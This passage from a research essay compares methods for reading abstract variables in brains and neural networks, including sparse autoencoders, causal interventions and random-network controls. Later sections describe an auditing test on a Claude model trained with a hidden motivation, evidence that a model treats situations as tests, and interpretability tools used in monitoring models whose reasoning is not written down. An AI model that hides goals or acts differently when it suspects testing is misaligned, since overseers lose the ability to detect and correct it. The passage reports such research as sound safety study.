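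Part of the change comes from looking at what neurons do as well as what activates them. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 that is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

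The evidence is mixed. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that explanations of single neurons in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, were less complete and less understandable than explanations based on the principal components of its activity. This result may depend on the network's age. Cammarata found that almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, another early image network, were interpretable, but that 99% to 100% were interpretable after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data.

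The percentages also depend on definitions. According to *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026), researchers may say that a unit has a single meaning because it fires on similar inputs, because a short description fits it, or because it plays one causal role. A unit can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how much weak activity is included and on what counts as "one thing".

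Even if every neuron had a single function, there would be many neurons to interpret. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B they tested, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within that limit fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed for each word or word fragment rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons.

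The results on language models don't remove the obstacle for brain recordings. Wang and colleagues' theorem suggests one reason the two might differ. With ReLU-like units, each unit in the optimal layer responds to one label, while with tanh-like units, most respond to a mix of labels. Qwen's neurons use a smooth function similar to the ReLU. The audits also mostly describe what a neuron detects or which words it promotes, and they don't show whether a hidden variable, such as the context in the reversal task, has its own neurons.

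### Three hundred million candidates

If single units don't reveal an abstract variable, researchers can test every way of grouping the conditions, as Bernardi and colleagues did. For m conditions, the number of dichotomies is

m! / (2 · (m/2)! · (m/2)!)

Each additional two-valued variable doubles the number of conditions, and the number of dichotomies grows much faster. The table also shows how many pairings of conditions the parallelism score (PS) requires for each dichotomy.

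| Two-valued variables | Conditions | Dichotomies | Pairings per dichotomy | Dichotomies above the chance range by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 35 | 24 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 6,435 | 40,320 | 146 |
| 5 | 32 | about 300 million | about 21 trillion | about 6.8 million |

The last column gives the number of dichotomies that would score more than two standard deviations above chance even if none were abstract, assuming normally distributed scores. Keeping the risk of even one such false alarm below 5% requires a stricter threshold, about 3 standard deviations for 35 dichotomies and about 6.3 for 300 million. A variable with a modest but real effect would then probably go unnoticed.

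The candidates also overlap. Swapping one condition from each side of the context dichotomy produces 16 of the other 34, so a strong code for context raises their scores too. For this reason, Bernardi and colleagues don't treat the spread of scores across dichotomies as a measure of chance. The count of 35 also includes only equal divisions of the eight conditions into two groups. Allowing unequal groups raises it to 127, and variables with three or more values would add to that.

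More conditions also require more data. For ordinary decoding, Bernardi and colleagues kept only neurons with at least 15 usable correct trials in every condition, or at least 120 trials across eight conditions. With 32 conditions, the same rule would require at least 480 trials, and the animal would have to complete them while the electrode was still recording the same neuron.

In practice, researchers therefore choose a few variables in advance. Bernardi and colleagues had registered their interest in context, value and action beforehand, which makes those results more trustworthy. But an experiment like this mostly finds variables that someone already suspected. If the monkeys had organized the task around something that never varied independently of the experimenters' variables, no dichotomy would have isolated it.

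In artificial networks, researchers can partly avoid having to name the variables first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two copies of a language model, one to turn a pattern of activity into a text description and the other to turn the description back into activity. The copies are trained to reconstruct the original activity accurately. When applied to Claude Opus 4.6, the method produced descriptions showing that the model sometimes treated its situation as a test even when its output didn't mention one, and other methods supported this. Such a description can suggest a variable, but researchers still have to test whether the network represents that variable in an abstract format. The method also requires copies of the network under study, which nobody can make of a brain.

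### The same recording, different answers

Even when researchers choose the variable in advance, the result depends on the analysis. In the monkeys' task, cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) showed an abstract code for context in all three brain areas before the picture appeared. A test that only checked whether the conditions formed a cluster for each context would have detected an abstract code only in the hippocampus, so a researcher using it on the same data could have reached the opposite conclusion about both frontal areas.

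A population can fail the clustering test simply because it also codes another variable strongly. Suppose two contexts and two values give four conditions, which form a rectangle in activity space. Changing the context moves the activity by 1 unit, and changing the value moves it by 3 units at right angles to that. Two conditions in the same context are then 3 units apart, while conditions in different contexts are either 1 or about 3.16 units apart, which averages 2.08. The contexts don't form clusters, because conditions from different contexts are on average closer together than those from the same one. But the coding directions for context are exactly parallel, so with little noise, a context decoder trained at one value works perfectly at the other.

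Bernardi and colleagues call the conclusion from clustering incorrect, which is true under their definition of abstraction because it requires only transfer. Someone who thinks abstraction must discard the differences between cases could defend the clustering test, but they would be disagreeing about what "abstraction" means rather than about the recordings.

Researchers have run into the same problem in language models. *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2026) re-examines a method for finding neurons that respond to one kind of factual relation. The method picked out different neurons depending on which internal signal the researchers measured. The number of relevant neurons also varied by relation, so a fixed cutoff would include too many for some relations and too few for others.

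### What researchers can reach

Networks and brains differ greatly in how much researchers can measure and change. The table compares a typical artificial network with the monkey study.

| | Artificial network | Monkey study |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | every unit at once, for any input | 1,378 neurons over many sessions, from electrode arrays with 16 or 24 contacts |
| Connections | every weight | unknown |
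| Learning | every example and every weight change | recordings began after training |
| Interventions | exact changes to any unit or weight | none |
| Repeats | as many training runs as the budget allows | two monkeys |

It takes many repeats to learn how often abstraction arises. Bernardi and colleagues trained their simulated network repeatedly and found that context became abstract in a considerable fraction of the runs, but not in all. The two monkeys gave similar results, but two animals are too few to show how often monkeys in general would develop the same format.

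Pooling neurons across sessions can also distort the scores. Suppose 100 neurons have equally large noise and the noise of every pair has a correlation of 0.1. Their average is then 3.3 times as noisy as it would be if the neurons were independent. Pooling treats neurons as independent, so a decoder fitted to pooled trials could look considerably better than any readout the animal's own brain could achieve. Correlations with a different pattern could have the opposite effect.

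Better access would help, but it doesn't guarantee understanding. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the worm *C. elegans*. Researchers mapped all its neurons and their connections, but the map alone didn't explain how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour. Barrett and colleagues make a similar point about artificial networks, which were still poorly understood in 2019 although researchers could measure everything in them. They expect brains, which are much more complicated, to be even harder to understand.

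### Sharing methods between the two fields

Fan and colleagues expected neuroscience to help mainly by inspiring networks with more brain-like objectives, learning rules and architectures. Barrett and colleagues argue more directly for sharing methods of analysis. Some methods need only recorded activity, so they work on both brains and networks. Canonical correlation analysis, which Zhou and colleagues used to compare rats, can also compare two networks or two stages of training. In one comparison, networks that learned the same task from different starting weights had overlapping subspaces even where individual units differed. This result favours measures of population activity, such as CCGP and PS, over matching single neurons between animals.

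Researchers can also use one system to predict the other. In work that Barrett and colleagues review, the intermediate layers of an image network best predicted recordings from macaque visual area V4, and its top layers best predicted recordings from the inferior temporal cortex. But a good prediction doesn't show that the two systems use the same variables in the same format.

Other methods for analyzing artificial networks are harder to apply to brains. Many rely on gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the output, and nobody can compute these for a brain. Neurons also communicate in pulses, and brains almost certainly don't learn by the standard training algorithm for networks. A method that works well on networks may therefore give misleading results on brains.

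Experimenters can sometimes get causal evidence without knowing how the neurons are connected. In an experiment that Barrett and colleagues describe, animals controlled a brain-machine interface with their recorded neural activity, and the researchers then changed how the interface translated that activity. The animals adapted when the new translation required patterns within the subspace their activity already occupied, but not when it required patterns outside it. The subspace therefore limited what the animals could learn, so it was more than a summary of the data.

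He and colleagues also recommend borrowing a framework from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes, which steps and representations it uses, and how its physical parts carry them out. A cash register, for example, adds numbers, may do so in decimal or binary, and may be mechanical or electronic. They think research on networks has concentrated on the physical parts and neglected the question of what the system computes.

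Asking that question also reduces the number of candidate abstractions to test. In the reversal task, anyone who keeps track of the context can infer the new answers after one mistake, so context is worth testing before millions of arbitrary groupings. But this reasoning depends on the researcher's understanding of the task, and an animal or a network may have found a different solution.

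## How far can present methods be trusted to read abstract variables?

A method for reading variables can mislead researchers by detecting structure that comes from the inputs or from the method itself, or by detecting a variable that is in the activity but that the system never uses. How likely each error is depends on the method and on what the researchers compare its results with.

### Linear decoders and untrained networks

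A linear decoder can find only a variable that the researcher has already named, and even a decoder that transfers perfectly may read something the system doesn't use. Researchers have also argued about how complex a decoder should be, because a complex one may memorize which activity goes with which label. Some proposed limiting how much a decoder can memorize, and others proposed reporting its complexity along with its accuracy. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) recount this debate in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* and say it was never resolved.

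Even a simple decoder can succeed on an untrained network. Suppose the inputs form a flat square centred on zero, with shape along one side and colour along the other. Yang and colleagues' formula then gives a parallelism score (PS) of 0.47 for a very wide layer of ReLU units with random weights. A researcher who found 0.47 in a trained network and compared it with 0, the value for unrelated patterns, might wrongly conclude that training produced a format that came from the inputs. Bernardi and colleagues' geometric random model would not reveal the mistake, because it scatters the conditions and so destroys the structure of the inputs too. An untrained copy of the network is a better comparison. For brains, recordings from the first days of learning can serve a similar purpose.

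*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such errors to a famous one in brain imaging. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Linear decoders, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper recommends treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives.

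### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders don't need labels. They approximate a pattern of activity x by a sum:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The d's are the directions in the learned dictionary, which researchers call features, and b is a constant pattern. The z's are zero or positive and show how strongly each feature is active. The dictionary often has 16 to 64 times as many features as the layer has units. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, training in the standard version minimizes the average of

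(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The second term favours explanations that use few features at a time, and λ sets how strongly. In another version, TopK, the autoencoder keeps only the k largest z's and sets the others to zero. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most and try to describe what those texts have in common. Early work on small language models found features for DNA sequences and legal terms, and later work applied the method to large models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

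However, the objective rewards sparsity, which is not the same as an abstract format. Suppose two variables each take the value 0 or 1, and the activity codes them along two perpendicular directions. When both are 1, the activity is (1, 1). The features (1, 0) and (0, 1) together reproduce it with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, but a single feature for the combination, (0.71, 0.71), reproduces it with a penalty of only 1.41. If the dictionary has room, training therefore favours a separate feature for the combination. The features for the two variables are then inactive when both variables are 1, even though the activity codes each variable in a perfectly abstract format.

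Sparse autoencoders also assume that each variable is absent from most inputs. This is a reasonable assumption for a mention of DNA, but it fits a rule or context less well, because some rule or context is always in force.

### Do repeated runs find the same features?

If sparse autoencoders recovered the model's own variables, training should give the same features every time. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random starting weights. Features come in no fixed order, so they used an algorithm that pairs features across two runs to maximize the total similarity. Each feature has one direction that determines when it is active and another that it adds to the reconstruction. They paired the features separately by each direction, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both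 times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. This threshold is lenient because it accepts directions up to about 45 degrees apart.

With dictionaries of about 32,000 features for the small model Pythia 160M, two runs shared 42% of their features. With dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, two runs shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in only one run. Some of these were still easy to describe, so any single run misses some interpretable features. For example, one was active for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another run was active for fragments of words.

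The result depends on the type of autoencoder and the amount of training data. The standard version, with the penalty, was more stable than TopK, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries had found that over 90% of features were shared. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of activity with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (words or word fragments). For one type applied to Gemma 2 2B, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. The autoencoders trained on less data reconstructed the activity almost as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features are reproducible.

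Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two runs on enough data converge to the same features, but only if the objective has a single best set of features and training finds it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the many different solutions training can reach, so more data alone may not remove it.

Some of the disagreement between runs may be harmless. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tested artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had their own directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Separate runs almost always found the first 80 again, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane, and different runs found different sets. The plane was more reproducible than the features within it. This is encouraging for research on abstraction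 because decoder transfer and PS do not depend on which axes are used to describe a subspace.

### Convincing features from random networks

A reproducible feature could still reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from the texts that activated it. A language model then judged whether the words highlighted in a set of passages fit that description.

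In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced each occurrence of a word with new random noise. A random network still gives each word a consistent pattern of activity, so a feature that responds to a single word is easy to find and describe.

Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activity was spread over words. A feature active for only one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active for eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models entropy rose in later layers, while in the random copies it tended to be lower and did not rise. They treat entropy as a rough indicator of abstractness, but it isn't sufficient alone, because the control with fresh noise had high entropy throughout. A feature can also be active for many words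 without coding any variable in the same way across situations.

Korznikov and colleagues tested the autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. The autoencoders explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. TopK, the fourth, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another type recovered 3 of the 3,200. Autoencoders can therefore recover the features in some cases, but the explained variance does not show whether they have.

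They also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping parts of the autoencoders at or near random values. In one version the dictionary stayed random, in another its directions could move only a limited distance from a random start, and in a third the weights that determine when each feature is active stayed random.

| Test | Fully trained | Restricted to random parts |
|---|---|---|
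| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading a named concept from single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one attribute without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the version with limited movement, each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, but it could still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any target at right angles to that start. Two random directions in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so the limit left plenty of room for learning. The comparison therefore doesn't show that random features are as good as learned ones, but it does show that good scores on these four tests can't establish that an autoencoder has found the model's own variables.

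### What interventions add

To test whether a system uses a variable, researchers change the system's activity and check whether the output changes as expected. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops a general theory of such tests, intended to guard against plausible explanations unrelated to how a model works internally.

The researcher begins with a simple algorithm that the network might be following. For example, a language model should complete "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. The test then has three steps:

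1. Run the model on a sentence in which the first person is the giver, and record the activity thought to carry the variable.
2. Run it on a sentence in which the second person is the giver, but replace that part of the activity with the recorded one.
3. Check whether the model now gives the answer that the algorithm would give with the other value of its variable.

The share of successful trials is the interchange intervention accuracy. Swapping activity that nothing later depends on would not change the answer.

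A swap can still mislead by opening a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose the first of two units has activity c, the context (+1 or −1), but the output ignores it. The second unit is always 0, and the output copies it. The activity is then (−1, 0) in context −1 and (1, 0) in context +1. If a researcher replaces the first pattern's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the second's, the activity becomes (0, 1) and the output changes from 0 to 1. The swap makes the context appear to affect the output, although it never does in normal operation.

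Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, describe a debate about such cases, in which defenders of the method answer that the resulting explanation still lets researchers predict and control the model. That may be enough for changing the model's behaviour, but not for finding out which variables the model uses by itself.

The shift that Li and Webb used on their small transformers is less open to this objection. They computed it from averages over many texts instead of searching for a direction that would change the output. In the two-unit example, the difference between the average activity in the two contexts is (2, 0), and adding it leaves the output unchanged, as it should.

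### Several explanations can pass the same test

Even a successful intervention may fit more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied this in networks small enough for a nearly exhaustive search. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes the exclusive-or of two inputs. A network could get the same answers in several ways, using different internal variables. For example, it could check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on, or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

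They searched for circuits, parts of the network that still give every answer correctly when the rest is removed. They found 85, and on average there were about 536 consistent ways to assign logical operations to a circuit's units. They also looked for places in the network where each of two candidate algorithms might be running. Both algorithms passed the intervention test perfectly, in 159 different placements in total.

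Larger networks made the problem worse, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. But the number fell when the researchers trained a network to compute several logical functions at once, up to about four. This fits earlier evidence that learning several tasks makes networks more orderly, and suggests that abstract variables may be easier to identify in networks with varied training.

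Two inputs that are each on or off give only four combinations, so many explanations fit. Realistic inputs rule out more explanations, but large networks also contain many more candidate circuits. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody knows whether the problem is as severe in language models, because nobody can enumerate all the circuits in one.

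Sutter and colleagues show that the test can become uninformative if researchers may look for the variable in any form. Researchers usually search for a variable along straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps between the activity and the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, some such map will match any network that does a task to any algorithm for it. The main assumption is that different inputs produce different activity. A sufficiently flexible map can then assign each activity pattern whatever value the algorithm requires, as a lookup table would.

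They tested the algorithm for sentences like the one about Juana on Pythia models. With nonlinear maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose during training along with the model's accuracy on the task. Restricting the maps to straight directions therefore lets the test distinguish a trained model from a random one, but the test will then miss variables that are coded in other ways, as some probably are.

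The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. As a further safeguard, researchers could borrow the approach of cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP), fitting the map in some conditions and running the interventions in others. A map that follows an abstract variable should still work in the new conditions, whereas a lookup table would have no entries for them. The map's complexity is also worth reporting, because in these experiments simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed.

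### Turning activity into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method turns activity into a description and then reconstructs the activity from it, so researchers don't have to choose candidate variables. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motivation. The motivation produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, and an auditor had to identify it without seeing the training data. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools.

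The descriptions also suggested that Claude was treating its situation as a test on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. We would expect a difference in this direction, but benchmark problems differ from ordinary conversations in many other ways, so similar coding requests from real conversations would make a better comparison.

The descriptions are sometimes wrong. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text the model had read. Researchers can catch such errors by checking the text, but errors about the model's internal reasoning are harder to detect. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of tokens for each pattern of activity.

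A good reconstruction of the activity doesn't guarantee a complete description. If a context accounts for 1% of the variance, a reconstruction that leaves it out loses only about 1% of the variance, however much the model's answer depends on that context.

The Jacobian lens is another way to describe a layer's activity in words, and it takes less compute. It estimates how small changes in that activity affect what comes later, averages these effects over many positions in text, and uses the result to read out concepts from intermediate layers. In a preliminary report in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved the lens by grouping similar activity, estimating the effects separately for each group, and giving little weight to groups with poor readouts. The new version more reliably revealed intermediate variables that a model used in its reasoning. It still applies a single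 linear map to each layer, so it shares the limits of other linear methods, and it may miss variables that have no convenient word.

In December 2026, Lindsey gave a mixed assessment of these tools. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses the tools in some of its monitoring, though its interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The need for them is growing because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

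### Breaking brain recordings into components

Methods like sparse autoencoders can also be applied to neurons. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes one from Harvard called DUNL, short for Deconvolutional Unrolled Neural Learning. It treats a neuron's activity as a sum of brief responses with a few recurring shapes. For one shape h, the contribution at time t is

a₁ · h(t − t₁) + a₂ · h(t − t₂) + …

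where the t's are the times at which the response occurs and the a's are its sizes. The method learns the shapes and keeps the number of responses small. It works on single neurons and single trials, whereas principal component analysis mainly captures trends across the whole recording.

The Harvard group used DUNL to separate signals for salience (how noticeable an event is) and value in dopamine neurons, which respond to both. Suppose a neuron's early response follows salience and its later response follows value. In one trial it fires six pulses early and two late, and in another two early and six late. Both trials total eight pulses, so the difference shows only when the two responses are separated. The group also applied DUNL to recordings of responses to whisker stimulation and to odours.

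Someone still has to label the components, and Ba asks whether they are the true ones. Finding a component for value also doesn't show that its format is abstract. Researchers could test that by feeding the sizes of the components to a decoder and measuring CCGP across conditions.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies a TopK autoencoder to a transformer trained on brain recordings. The autoencoder's features describe the transformer's activity, so they may reflect how the transformer processes the recordings as well as what the neurons do. To check that a feature reflects the neurons, researchers would have to look for it in the original recordings.

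Perturbing neurons can provide causal evidence, but usually about a region or a type of cell, as in Maor and colleagues' experiment on rats. Changing a single variable requires much finer control. In the earlier example, two neurons have activity c + v and c − v, where c is the context and v the value. Raising the first neuron's activity by 2 and leaving the second's unchanged raises both c and v by 1. To change the context alone, the experimenter has to change both neurons' activity by the same amount.

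In a real population, this would mean controlling many neurons at once, each by the right amount, while the rest of the brain reacts. An unnatural pattern could also open a pathway that the animal doesn't normally use, as in the example with two units. Using patterns that the animal's own neurons have produced in the other context would help. If activating one of these patterns shifted the animal's choices to the other rule, even with pictures not used to find the pattern, this would be strong evidence that the brain uses an abstract code.

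### Optimists and sceptics

Cammarata makes the most optimistic case, arguing that most neurons are now understandable in models with up to trillions of weights. According to Cammarata, researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because early networks seemed hopelessly tangled, but they misread the evidence, such as a neuron in one image model that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The best supporting result is still the improved version of InceptionV1, whose last layer is readable. If that result holds more widely, researchers can study a network's own units instead of using a sparse autoencoder, a second network whose features change from run to run.

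The sceptics' best result is that an algorithm perfectly matched language models with random weights, which shows that a causal test can succeed completely where there is nothing to find. Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, adds that feeling one has understood something is poor evidence that the explanation is true, and that simple explanations are not always correct. But Thompson also expects networks to become more intelligible as researchers develop better tools and concepts, which supports the optimists.

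The two results conflict less than they seem to. The perfect match required a very flexible map, which isn't needed to read a network's own neurons. However, many descriptions of neurons rely on automatic scoring, and random networks can do well on such tests. Running the same pipeline on an untrained network's neurons would show how much of the apparent clarity comes from training.

Good descriptions of familiar text may also fail on unfamiliar text. testingthewaters notes that one of the original aims of interpretability was to anticipate problems before anyone observes them, including in situations outside the training data. For an abstract variable, this means testing a description in conditions that were not used to produce it, then changing the activity to see whether the output changes accordingly. Lampinen and colleagues' truth decoder would have failed such a test in some role-play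 conversations.
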